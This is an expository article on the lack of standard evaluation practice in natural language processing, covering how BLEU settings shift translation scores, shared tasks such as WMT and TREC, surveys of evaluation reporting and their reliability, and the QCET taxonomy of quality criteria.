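# The lack of standard evaluation practice in natural language processing

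## What an NLP evaluation consists of and what a standard would fix

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds systems to work with human language. Some systems label text, for instance by marking a review as positive or a word as the name of a company; others search documents or answer questions. Natural language generation (NLG) is the part of NLP in which systems produce text, such as summaries, translations or replies. To evaluate any of these systems, researchers run it on a sample of inputs and judge the outputs. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) point out in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* that a system can be scored only through what it does.

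The evaluation protocol is the full set of choices behind such a score. Most NLP tasks have no protocol that everyone follows, so two researchers can use the same name for scores they obtained in quite different ways.

### Two translation scores, 30 and 31

Suppose one paper reports a BLEU score of 30 for its translation system and another paper reports 31 for a different system. BLEU is an automatic metric, meaning a score that a program computes from a system's outputs. It runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference, a text (usually by a human translator) that serves as the model answer. Before anyone can call the second system better, all of the following must be identical:

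- The test sentences, and the direction of translation. This sounds trivial, but Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, noted that the much-used English–German test set from the 2014 edition of WMT, the annual machine translation conference, exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004. Many papers do not specify which one they used.
- The references, including how many there are for each sentence.
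- The treatment of the text before scoring: how the program splits it into words (tokenisation), what it does with punctuation, and whether capital letters count.
- The remaining settings of BLEU, such as the longest word sequence it counts and its handling of sequences that never match.
- The data used to train and tune the systems, and the preparation of that data, if the claim is that one *method* is better and not merely that one finished system is.

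The effects are easy to measure. Post scored the output of one translation system from 2017 under different settings. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) trained English–German systems that differed only in data preparation.

| What changed | Languages | BLEU, first setting | BLEU, second setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, or two | English–Finnish | 22.04 | 25.25 | Post |
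| A common external tokeniser, or the one inside WMT's scoring script | German–English | 31.2 | 33.0 | Post |
| Capital letters count, or do not | German–English | 33.0 | 34.2 | Post |
| Longest training sentences kept: 60 word pieces, or 120 | English–German | 26.6 | 30.9 | Marie and colleagues |
| Capitalisation made uniform in the data, or left alone | English–German | 30.9 | 31.5 | Marie and colleagues |

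The translation system stays the same in the first three rows. Every change except the last moves the score by more than the one point separating the two imaginary papers.

Even when everything matches, the gap could be luck, since another sample of sentences might have reversed it, or it could be too small for a reader to notice. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of systems. It estimated that when two systems differ by 1.06 BLEU points, human judges prefer the higher-scoring one about 65% of the time. A two-point gap between a system and its own improved version matched the human ranking in about 90% of cases, but the same gap between unrelated systems matched it in only about 55%. These figures come from one company's data and shift somewhat on public test sets. Still, systems from different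 teams are normally unrelated, so a 31 against a 30 is very weak evidence that one is better, even when the scoring is flawless.

### The choices behind a score

Anyone who evaluates an NLP system makes six choices, deliberately or by default.

An evaluation starts with a quality criterion, the aspect of quality it assesses, such as grammaticality. Belz and colleagues suggest identifying the criterion by asking what makes one system better than another in the evaluation. For BLEU, the literal answer is that the better system's outputs are more similar to the references, which is not quite the same as translating better. If the reference is "The meeting starts at noon", a system loses points for "The meeting begins at noon". Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or quality it is said to measure, is therefore imperfect for BLEU. The criterion is also separate from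 the design of the experiment. Belz and colleagues compare a study in which eight people booked flights by talking to a system with one in which 200 paid participants used a search engine. The experiments differ in almost every other way, but both measure how fast users finish a task.

Researchers usually divide a dataset into parts for training, tuning and testing, a division called the split. Given 10,000 film reviews, a team might train a classifier on 8,000, use 1,000 to adjust its settings, and use the last 1,000 only for the final score. A benchmark is a dataset or set of datasets with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community must adopt it as a shared framework. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. A model trained on the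 1,000 test reviews and their labels may just reproduce the labels it memorized.

The next step is to score the outputs. Automatic metrics are cheap to run and repeatable, but different metrics can rank the same systems differently. Marie and colleagues show that at WMT 2020, one Japanese–English system beat another by 26.6 to 25.5 in BLEU, while the other scored slightly higher in chrF, a metric that compares characters (0.536 to 0.535). Human judges also ranked the system with the higher chrF score first. People can instead do all the scoring, and inter-annotator agreement then measures how far they give the same label or rating to the same item. If two annotators label 100 replies as polite or rude and agree on 80, their raw agreement is 80%. Researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare the outputs of other systems.

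How a system is run matters more than it once did. A language model's answer depends on the wording of the prompt, the randomness in its sampling and the number of attempts it gets. An evaluation harness is software that prompts a model with benchmark items, extracts its answers and scores them, so it sets many of these details, sometimes without the user noticing. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The University of Amsterdam's system had a model produce a pool of candidate translations for each passage, with each attempt refining earlier ones, and then had language models vote between candidates two at a time until one won. On the previous year's test data, this voting clearly beat the simpler approach of grading each candidate separately, so a score from such a system reflects the procedure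 as well as the model.

After scoring, a significance test estimates how easily a difference in scores could have arisen from the choice of test items. The size of the difference is a poor guide to this. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with the same token repeated 10,000 times, which lowered BLEU from 25.5 to 18.7, but they found no statistically significant difference between the two outputs.

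The last part of an evaluation is the report, which determines what a reader can check. If it includes item-level results, meaning the system's output and score on each test item, others can apply a different metric or run a significance test that the report left out, which they can't do from an average alone. A reproduction study repeats an earlier evaluation to see whether it gives the same result, so it needs a written record of the earlier choices. If the first team asked annotators "Is this summary clear?" and published only the mean rating, a second team has to guess the question.

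The order of the steps matters because a careful later step can't repair a bad earlier one. If the test data is contaminated, for example, a model can have a statistically significant lead only because it memorized more of that data.

### Three meanings of "standard"

When researchers call an evaluation practice standard, they often mean only that it is common. Even a nearly universal practice can lack a precise definition, as the use of BLEU shows. Marie and colleagues surveyed how 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 evaluated their systems. They found that 98.8% used BLEU and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. But when Post tried to determine which configuration of BLEU seven well-cited papers had used, he could not do so for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

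Post's example of better practice is parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Parsing researchers compared scores safely across papers for decades because they shared one scoring program, whose settings file specifies details such as whether punctuation counts (it does not). His own tool, SacreBLEU, attempts the same for translation. It downloads the reference translations, applies a fixed tokenisation and prints a line recording the test set, the number of references, the treatment of capitals and the software version. This works only if both scores being compared come from SacreBLEU. Marie and colleagues found papers that compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, or left out the line of settings.

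"Standard" has the stronger meaning of an agreed protocol in a shared task, a competition in which organisers fix the data and the scoring for all entrants. For its 2026 general translation task, WMT (2026) planned to release unseen documents on 18 June and collect translations by 2 July. Systems in the constrained track had to have under 20 billion parameters and released weights, and they competed only against one another. Each passage came with instructions, for example about formality or terminology, and failing to follow them would count as a translation error. Human judges were to evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

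Entrants to that task can compare their results in a way that is not possible for the 30 and the 31. But the agreed protocol covers only one year's task. The 2025 organisers used one method of human annotation for most language pairs and a different one for two of them, and for 2026 they planned to switch to judging translations in contrast with each other. A rise in a team's result from one year to the next could reflect any of these differences in method. The protocol also does not bind someone who downloads the test set afterwards and scores a new system independently, which is how most published comparisons are made.

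A formal standard is a document agreed through a recognised standards body such as ISO/IEC, two international organisations that publish technical standards jointly. Belz and colleagues mention one on evaluating NLP systems that was in preparation in 2025. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022) use the word more loosely in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, for a collection of recommended good practices, which they wrote because they thought the field lacked common ones. Such recommendations are best seen as proposals for practices that researchers could adopt as habits.

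A standard can either fix a choice or require researchers to disclose it. If both translation papers disclose their tokenisation and the two differ, the reader learns that the scores are not comparable but can't correct for the difference without the systems' outputs. Fixing the tokenisation would prevent this problem and take almost no effort. Fixing the quality criterion is harder to justify, because a hotel-booking site and a hospital reasonably want different things from a summary. A more modest aim there is for everyone who writes "fluency" to mean the same thing by it.

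### From retrieval tests to prompted models

Complaints about incomparable evaluations are older than most of the field's methods. Karen Sparck Jones reviewed two decades of experiments on document search in *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978*, a chapter of the 1981 book *Information Retrieval Experiment*. She found that researchers had failed to build on earlier tests. Individual tests had too few controls, and methods varied so much between tests that nobody could be sure how the results related. She mainly blamed poor methodological standards, but granted that large tests were laborious and beyond many projects' means. She also noted that performance depends on the documents and users as much as on the search mechanism. An experiment that varies only the mechanism on a single collection therefore can't show how performance would change with other documents or users, and the same limitation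 applies to every later benchmark.

The American government largely funded the organised response. In the mid-1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at the defence research agency DARPA promoted what became the Common Task Framework, which Raji and colleagues describe as combining public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their submissions. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) applied the idea to extracting facts from text, starting with naval messages and reports of terrorist incidents. According to *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024), the third MUC formally introduced precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct items that the system finds). The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) applied the same approach to search, using shared documents and topics. *Performance Evaluation in Multimedia Retrieval*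 (2024) traces TREC's design to the Cranfield experiments, which had long been the model for retrieval tests. WMT followed for translation in 2006.

Shared evaluations brought real gains but also drew objections. *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*, from the mid-1990s, lists among their drawbacks the cost of producing the data and a tendency to exclude novelty, because every site works on the same tasks. Sparck Jones, in *Natural language processing* (1995), wrote of an evaluation "binge" but thought the field had gained enormously from being pushed into it.

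Each of these competitions tested a narrow, practical task. The multi-task benchmark GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor SuperGLUE instead combined several English tasks, and their creators presented them as a framework for research towards general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that the tasks look like a convenience sample, chosen because they were available rather than derived from any theory of what understanding involves. Their objection is to the benchmarks' construct validity, not to the usefulness of the individual tasks.

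With today's general language models, the evaluator often just writes a prompt and trains nothing. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, most using large language models, and the organisers collected the other 24 from such models and online translation services. The organisers chose recent source texts, including news from February 2025, to limit contamination. The system that came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges.

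Concerns about NLP evaluation are mostly familiar, though prompting and undisclosed training data make old choices matter more. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and sorts their complaints into 22 recurring concerns, many of which current critics of language model testing raise again. Reproducibility accounted for 1.7% of the papers up to 2021 and 15% of those from 2022 to 2024, while none of the later papers raised the reliability of statistical tests.

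## How surveys of evaluation practice are made and how far to trust them

Much of the evidence that NLP lacks standard evaluation practice comes from surveys that sample published papers and record how each one evaluated its systems. A finding such as "a quarter of papers ran a significance test" depends on which papers the surveyors read, what they accepted as a test, and whether a second reader would have given the same answers.

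### From conference proceedings to a percentage

Surveyors begin by choosing venues and years. *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005–2014* (Gkatzia and Mahamood, 2015) covers 79 papers on complete text-generating systems, drawn from two specialist NLG meetings, five general NLP conferences and some journals. Surveyors then screen out papers that don't fit. For *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam started with papers from three 2021 conferences, kept those whose titles referred to a generation problem, and dropped those without modelling results, which left 66.

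Next they write a coding scheme, a list of questions to ask of every paper with rules for answering them. Gehrmann and colleagues count a paper as justifying its choice of metric only if it gives a reason other than that earlier work used the same one. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, ignore the phrase "significantly better" unless the paper also reports a statistical calculation. Looser rules would produce higher percentages from the same papers.

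Annotators then read the papers and fill in the answers, ideally with some overlap so that someone can measure inter-annotator agreement. Raw agreement looks too good when most answers are the same. If two readers each answer "no" at random for 90% of papers, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

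If annotators would agree 82% of the time by chance, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two annotators labelled the same 22 papers for Gkatzia and Mahamood and reached a kappa of 0.82, which is high.

The last step is counting, and the resulting percentage can depend on whether papers or uses of a method are counted. In that survey, 50 of the 79 papers (63%) evaluated text by asking people for their opinion of it. The published table gives 45.4% because it divides those 50 by the 110 total uses of all methods, and one paper can use several.

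Three surveys from 2026 used software for much of the reading. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to pick out 1,891 papers with human evaluation of longer texts, and people then read a sample. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract answers to the survey's questions from whole papers. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched for keywords instead.

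| Survey | Papers analysed | Published | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gkatzia and Mahamood | 79 on complete NLG systems | 2005–2014 | Type of evaluation |
| Marie and colleagues | 769 on translation | 2010–2020 | Metrics and other evaluation methods used |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 200 (100 NLP, 100 computer vision) | 2017–2021 | Type of metric, test data and analysis |
| Gehrmann and colleagues | 66 on NLG | 2021 | Recommendations followed, out of 29 |
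| Dhar and colleagues | 257 about evaluation itself | 1981–2024 | Concerns raised |
| Mei and colleagues | 284 with human evaluation, read by people | 2024–2025 | Details reported, out of 20 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,334 on NLG | 2020–2025 | Methods and quality criteria used |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | 24,291 on NLG | 1952–2025 | Keywords for methods and criteria |

### Four surveys of evaluation as a whole

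Gkatzia and Mahamood sorted evaluations into intrinsic ones, which assess the text itself using a metric or people's ratings, and extrinsic ones, which measure what the text achieves, such as helping readers make better decisions. Of the papers they surveyed, 59 (74.7%) had only an intrinsic evaluation, 12 had only an extrinsic one and 8 had both. Cost is a likely reason that extrinsic evaluations were rarer. They cite one, of a system called STOP, that cost £75,000 over 20 months.

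Measures of output quality, mostly automatic metrics, appeared in 68% of the papers from general NLP conferences but only 31% of those from NLG meetings. The evidence for trends over time is much weaker. The share of papers testing whether users succeeded at a task fell from 24% (six papers) in the earliest group to 6.6% (two papers) in the latest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The apparent shift towards intrinsic evaluation was not significant either, although Gehrmann and colleagues later cited the survey as showing that its share was increasing.

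Hutchinson and colleagues looked at machine learning more broadly. Of their 100 NLP papers, all from the main ACL conference, 97 evaluated a model. Accuracy was the most common type of metric (47 papers), and 78 papers used test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 24 reported statistical significance, and 10 gave error bars or another measure of variation. Fewer of the vision papers reported significance (7 of 98), but slightly more gave error bars (16).

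Their main argument is about what such results can tell someone who wants to *use* a model. Suppose a clinic wants software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine, and reads that one classifier is 95% accurate. To treat that figure as a verdict on the software, the clinic must accept six assumptions:

- Only the consequences of using the software matter, and not, say, how its makers obtained the training messages.
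- The messages, the predictions and the correct labels capture everything relevant about the clinic.
- Once the software has made a prediction, the message no longer matters, so nobody needs to check whether the errors fall mainly on one group of patients.
- Every benefit and harm fits on a single numerical scale.
- Missing an emergency is exactly as bad as a false alarm.
- The test messages resemble the ones the clinic receives.

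The counts support part of this argument by showing how often researchers use accuracy and familiar test data. The claim that researchers rely on all six assumptions is an interpretation. Hutchinson and colleagues also grant that a narrow test makes sense for comparing learning methods, so the problem arises when someone assumes the result also holds for an application.

Gehrmann and colleagues proposed recommendations for evaluation and checked whether papers followed them. Of the papers they checked, 84% used several datasets and 73% ran a human evaluation, but only 30% gave a reason for their choice of metric and 29% discussed the limitations of their method. Of the 48 papers with a human evaluation, 12 tested its results for significance, and none did a power analysis, which estimates how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Two papers released their system's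 outputs on the test set.

The survey's best-known figure is that papers followed 27% of the recommendations on average, with a range from 6.5% to 58.1%. Those extremes equal 2 and 18 out of 31, although the published list has 29 items, and the stated total of 2,046 judgements is also 66 times 31. The average therefore seems to treat a recommendation that doesn't apply as one the paper failed to follow. If inapplicable cases are left out, the published counts come to 534 of 1,649, or 32%. (The paper also says that 36.7% of judgements were positive, which matches neither calculation.)

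A low average doesn't prove that practice is inconsistent. If every paper followed the same eight recommendations and ignored the rest, the average would be about 27%, but the field would still have a standard, though a minimal one. The complete absence of power analysis is also a consistent practice, though a bad one. The recommendations that some papers followed and others didn't are better evidence of inconsistency. For example, 57% of papers combined metrics of different kinds. Of the papers with human evaluations, 58% described who took part and 40% checked the validity of the ratings.

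Dhar and colleagues surveyed criticism of evaluation rather than evaluation practice itself. They kept the 194 papers from about 5,000 search results in which evaluation was a central topic, then added 63 from the reference lists of those papers. Reference lists contain only earlier work, so this step probably tilts the collection towards older papers. The trends are also based on few papers. For example, the growing share of papers about reproducibility comes from 3 papers in the earlier period and 12 in the later one.

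Dhar and colleagues also compared their 22 concerns with the checklists that authors complete when submitting to the ACL conferences or to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The ACL checklist covers eight: contamination, data splits, human evaluation, the specification of metrics, whether the task supports the claim, statistical tests, transparency, and reproducibility. The NeurIPS checklist covers all of these except contamination and the specification of metrics. Neither covers the other 14, which include construct validity, errors in the reference labels, sample size, and the fairness of comparisons between models.

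The count of eight is generous because a concern counts as covered if a question touches any part of it. "Human evaluation" counts because the checklists include questions about participants' instructions and pay, although the answers don't establish that the ratings are any good. The ACL item counted under contamination discourages tuning a system on held-out data. An author could comply and still use a model whose original training data included the test questions. The mapping is good evidence of what conferences ask, but papers may still not address a covered concern.

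### What disagreement between annotators means

Two readers may disagree about whether a paper reports something because the paper is unclear, which is evidence of poor reporting, or because the coding scheme is unclear, which makes the survey's results less reliable.

Mei and colleagues took unusual care, refining their questions over four rounds and training annotators for three weeks. Even so, the annotators matched the lead authors' answers to the yes/no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51. Mei and colleagues report that some questions were harder because papers place the information differently and because some answers need interpretation, so both explanations probably apply. Agreement figures for each question would help to separate the two, but the agreement test used only five papers, too few for such a breakdown.

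The June 2026 text also gives a second version of these figures, in a passage meant as a template for good reporting. There, agreement on the yes/no questions is 73%, with a kappa of 0.54. The gap between the versions is wider for multiple-choice questions, where the methods section gives kappas of 0.52 and 0.46 and the template gives 0.25 to 0.3. Both versions describe the same five papers, so at least one is wrong. The yes/no findings are usable either way, but the multiple-choice findings call for more caution.

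Other surveys have similar gaps. The annotators' workloads in Gkatzia and Mahamood add up to at most 65 different papers, not 79. Gehrmann and colleagues had one person annotate each paper, so they have no agreement figure, and they advise readers to consider only the overall trends. Hutchinson and colleagues divided the papers among themselves, settled the labels by discussion and did not report agreement either. The checklist that Dhar and colleagues filled in for PRISMA-ScR, a reporting standard for reviews of this kind, shows that they did not register the review in advance, report the date of their last search or give their full search queries.

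### Reporting something is not doing it well

Most surveyors check only whether a paper mentions something. Gehrmann and colleagues, for example, accept any significance test without asking whether it was the right one. They found that 82% of papers with a human evaluation documented the study's questions and set-up. They note that this looks better than the findings of Howcroft, Belz and colleagues in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* because they did not require papers to define each quality criterion. A paper that asks raters to score "coherence" from 1 to 5 without defining the word would meet only Gehrmann and colleagues' looser standard.

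Because of this leniency, the surveys overstate how many papers report details adequately. They can also understate what researchers did, because a team may have trained its raters carefully but left that out for lack of space. A survey of reporting is therefore strong evidence of what a reader can check or repeat, but much weaker evidence of the quality of the work.

Low totals also need careful interpretation, since some details won't apply to every paper. Mei and colleagues found that over half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details they looked for. They expect a paper to report about 15 or 16.

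### Which papers the surveys leave out

Most of these surveys cover only NLG, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as parsing or document search, where evaluation has a different history. Nearly all draw mainly on large conferences, and they leave out the reports that companies publish when they release new models. Specialist venues can differ from general ones in either direction. Schmidtová and colleagues, for example, found human evaluation in 53% of papers at INLG, the main NLG conference, and in 36% at general NLP venues.

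Small samples add uncertainty even within the chosen venues. A share of 29% among the 66 papers in Gehrmann and colleagues has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, assuming the papers are effectively a random sample. An appendix table in Mei and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.0013 for a share of 52%, which is far too small. With 284 papers, the correct value is about 0.03, which is consistent with the range they state elsewhere in the paper.

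### Language models as survey readers

Software removes the limit on sample size but introduces errors. Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough check of these. They had three language models answer four yes/no questions about each of 14,171 papers, such as whether it used an LLM judge, and a fourth model review the combined answers. People then labelled 110 papers that the models had accepted as NLG research. The models' final answers matched the human labels on 95% of papers for LLM judges and 90% for human evaluation, but only 77% for whether the paper was about NLG. The two human readers agreed with each other on only 82% of papers for that last question, so much of the problem is that the category is hard to judge. To look for papers the models had wrongly rejected, people also checked 120 of the rejected papers and agreed with 117 of the rejections.

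The models did much worse on details. On the task of extracting comparisons between LLM judges and people, human readers found about 14 results per paper and the model found about 4, mainly because converting the PDFs to text lost most of the tables. Yang and colleagues therefore used human readers for that analysis. Schmidtová and colleagues also tried a language model, but found that it missed too much detail and used keywords instead. In a test on 51 papers, the keywords found 82% of what human annotators had recorded.

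High accuracy can be misleading when nearly all the correct answers are the same. Mei and colleagues used a language model to extend their survey beyond the papers that people had read, and reported only questions on which it was at least 75% accurate. It was 88% accurate on whether a paper mentions an ethics review, but only 11% of the papers read by people mention one, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 89%. Its perfect score on power analysis is equally uninformative, because none of the papers read by people had one. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have revealed the problem. The model used to select papers also included many that did not belong, and people rejected 72 of the 356 they checked.

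Dhar and colleagues used two language models to label the concerns in each paper, and the models gave identical labels for 84.4% of papers (kappa 0.835). A person had already assigned most papers to a broad area, such as data or reporting, which made agreement easier by limiting the labels the models could choose from. Dhar and colleagues then checked all 257 papers by hand, which is a much better safeguard than the agreement figure, but they don't say how many labels they changed.

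Whether a survey finds a trend can even depend on its method. In the counts from Mei and colleagues, papers with human evaluation of longer texts made up 21% of all papers at both ACL 2023 and EMNLP 2025, another major NLP conference. As a share of papers about generating longer texts, they fell from 66% to 41%. Both results are correct because work on longer texts grew so quickly.

The surveys by Yang and colleagues and by Schmidtová and colleagues differ more sharply. Yang and colleagues found that human evaluation fell from 51% of NLG papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while Schmidtová and colleagues found no significant trend over the decade to 2025. Yang and colleagues found LLM judges in 46% of papers from 2025, but the other survey's counts work out at no more than about 15%. The two samples cover different tasks, and Schmidtová and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound because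 they chose keywords to avoid false matches. The higher figure for LLM judges is probably closer to the truth for the large conferences, because it agreed well with human readers. The disagreement over human evaluation is harder to settle, because Schmidtová and colleagues dropped workshops from their data after 2022. They say workshop papers report human evaluation less often, so dropping them could hide a modest fall.

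## Saying what is being measured

Two papers that report a score for "fluency" may have measured different things, and a third that reports "grammaticality" may have measured the same thing as one of them. This problem comes before any question about data or metrics, because readers cannot compare two results without knowing what each paper measured.

### One name, many meanings

The main evidence is a 2020 survey by Howcroft and colleagues. They screened all 578 papers from INLG and its European counterpart between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. They counted each quality criterion in each paper as a separate evaluation, which gave 478 evaluations. For each one, they looked for the criterion's name, its definition and the question raters answered.

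Papers gave no name for the criterion in 98 cases, no definition in 279 (58%) and no question for evaluators in 311 (65%). They used 204 different names, each about twice on average. Howcroft and colleagues then grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure, regardless of name, and found 71 distinct criteria, about a third of the number of names.

Papers also used the same name for different criteria. They used "fluency" in 15 senses, "readability" in 10 and "coherence" in 8. (The published list for "fluency" repeats one combination, so the correct number may be 14.) About half of the senses of "fluency" were single criteria, such as grammaticality or whether a human could have written the text. The others combined several criteria. In 50 evaluations, raters had to judge two or more criteria in one question, like "how grammatical and readable is this text?" A rater who finds a text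 grammatical but hard to read must still give one score, and another rater may weigh the two criteria differently.

Belz and colleagues quote three papers from 2020 that all report fluency. Yu and colleagues describe the task only as "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys asks whether the text is "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". Pan and colleagues ask whether it "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". Suppose two systems generate quiz questions, and these are typical outputs:

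| Output | Reads smoothly (Yu) | Grammatical (Van de Cruys) | Grammatical and logical (Pan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: "What is the name of the city that is the city in which Mozart was born?" | No | Yes | Yes |
| System B: "How many symphonies did Mozart write before he was born?" | Yes | Yes | No |

System B wins under the first definition, the systems tie under the second, and system A wins under the third, but all three papers would report the result as fluency. Even the first column is partly a guess, because Yu and colleagues give little more than the name, and Belz and colleagues acknowledge that the question raters were asked might change how they interpret it.

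Papers that define a term can still disagree about what it means. One such term is "hallucination", the usual word for content that a language model makes up. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, only five of which lacked a definition. The definitions differ in what raters check the output against (the source text, knowledge of the world, or the output itself), whether a statement must contradict that reference or merely lack support in it, and how many kinds of error they distinguish.

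A system summarising an article about a mayor's resignation might add, correctly, that she was born in Leeds, which the article doesn't mention. A rater who counts statements the article doesn't support will mark this as a hallucination. A rater who counts only contradictions of the article, or who checks statements against the facts, will not. If a tenth of the system's summaries contain such an addition and none contain any other error, its hallucination rate is 10% by the first method and zero by the other two.

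Most of the 64 evaluations checked outputs against the source text and seven used outside knowledge, but for 11 papers the surveyors couldn't tell which was used. Under one definition, an output gets the bad score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct, gibberish also gets this". The surveyed papers mentioned hallucination and human evaluation especially often, so the typical paper may well be vaguer about what it measures.

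### Taking an evaluation apart

Part of the confusion arises because authors define a criterion by describing their experiment. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, proposed separating what an evaluation assesses from how it does so, in two steps:

- quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure
- evaluation measure + experiment design = evaluation method

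The mode consists of three choices. An evaluation is objective if it counts or times something and subjective if it relies on raters' opinions. It is absolute if raters see one system's outputs at a time and relative if they see several systems' side by side. It is also either intrinsic or extrinsic, a distinction Gkatzia and Mahamood used in their survey. The design is everything else someone needs to know to run the experiment, including the number of outputs, how the researchers chose them, who the raters are, the scale, and the instructions.

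One criterion, such as spelling accuracy, can have several measures. One team could ask raters which of two texts has fewer spelling errors, another could ask them to score a single text from 1 to 5, and a third could have a program count misspelled words. Once the second team decides on 20 student raters, 100 texts and the exact wording of its question, it has a method.

Separating criterion, mode and design helps a reader predict how a second evaluation should compare with the first. If both are well run and assess the same criterion on the same systems and data, they should usually favour the same system, even with different scales or raters. If the mode and design also match, the scores themselves should be close. If the criterion differs, the two evaluations can favour different systems without contradicting each other. Poor raters or scales can also make evaluations of the same criterion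 disagree.

### The QCET taxonomy

QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy) is a tree of 111 named and defined criteria. Belz and colleagues started from the 71 in the 2020 survey. They added others that seemed logically to be missing, then deleted any for which they found no published example, which left 92. They then surveyed two random samples of 60 papers from the main ACL conferences of 2022 to 2024, this time covering all of NLP and automatic metrics as well as human evaluation. They added 19 more criteria, nearly all from metrics, for evaluations that fitted nowhere in the tree.

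The two surveys contained 455 evaluations, and Belz and colleagues regard the small number of additions as strong support for the tree's coverage. It is decent support, but the people who sorted the evaluations had also built the tree, and broad entries near the top can accommodate almost anything. The number of criteria isn't settled either. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), published two months earlier, lists 114, so anyone who cites a QCET criterion should state the version.

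To find a criterion in the tree, a user answers a question at each of three levels:

1. What does the evaluation compare the output with? It may be nothing at all, the input, a set of target outputs (references), or something outside the system, such as a user or a database of facts.
2. What type of quality is it? *Correctness* means an absence of countable errors, so it is possible to say what a perfect output would be. *Goodness* has a better and a worse end but no definable maximum, since someone could always make a fluent text more fluent. A *feature* is a property that may be welcome or unwelcome. Complexity is bad in a text simplifier and may be good in a story generator.
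3. Does the evaluation concern the form of the output, its content, or the output as a whole?

The individual criteria come below these levels. Each has a published example, sample questions for raters, and a definition that begins "A better system". Grammaticality, for instance, is a type of correctness that concerns form and can be judged from the output alone. BLEU falls under similarity to target outputs.

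Belz and colleagues work through an evaluation that Novikova and colleagues published in 2018. Its raters saw some data and two systems' descriptions of it side by side, and scored each description on a six-point scale for what the paper calls "naturalness". The paper doesn't define the term, but it does give the question: "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" The mapping goes as follows:

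1. The question mentions neither the data nor the other description, so the criterion concerns the output in its own right. (Seeing the other text may still have influenced the raters, but that is a matter of design.)
2. It doesn't ask about errors, and nobody could specify a maximally native-sounding sentence, so it isn't correctness. More is always better, so it isn't a feature. That leaves goodness.
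3. A sentence can sound foreign because of its wording or because of what it says, so the criterion applies to the output as a whole.
4. This branch contains "humanlikeness", and beneath it the more specific "native speaker likeness", which matches the question.

A user who searched the tree for the paper's own word would have found "naturalness", in a different branch. That criterion depends on the situation. For example, "Is your bank account overdrawn?" is native English but unnatural in the middle of a recipe. When the name and the question conflict, Belz and colleagues go by the question, since that is what raters answer.

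In the rest of the decomposition, the mode is subjective, intrinsic and relative, and the six-point scale is part of the design. Someone checking the finding could change the scale, keep the question, and still test the same claim.

### Objections to a shared vocabulary

The people who produced the 71 criteria often disagreed about which one applied. Howcroft and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In their second test, on ten papers, nine annotators working alone reached 0.12 on the choice of criterion. Pairs who first settled on a joint answer reached 0.19, and the five most consistent annotators reached 0.25. Those five reached 0.64 on the type of rating scale, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their low agreement on criteria. The team revised its guidelines once more before the final annotation but didn't test agreement again.

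Howcroft and colleagues attribute the low agreement between annotators to unclear papers, the difficulty of telling a criterion from a mode, and cases where one annotator chose several criteria for a single name. All three explanations are plausible, and the first supports their case, since the annotators were trained and spent nearly half an hour on each paper. But the low agreement means that another team would probably not have found exactly 71 criteria or 15 senses of "fluency". The counts of missing definitions and questions are much more reliable, because they require far less interpretation.

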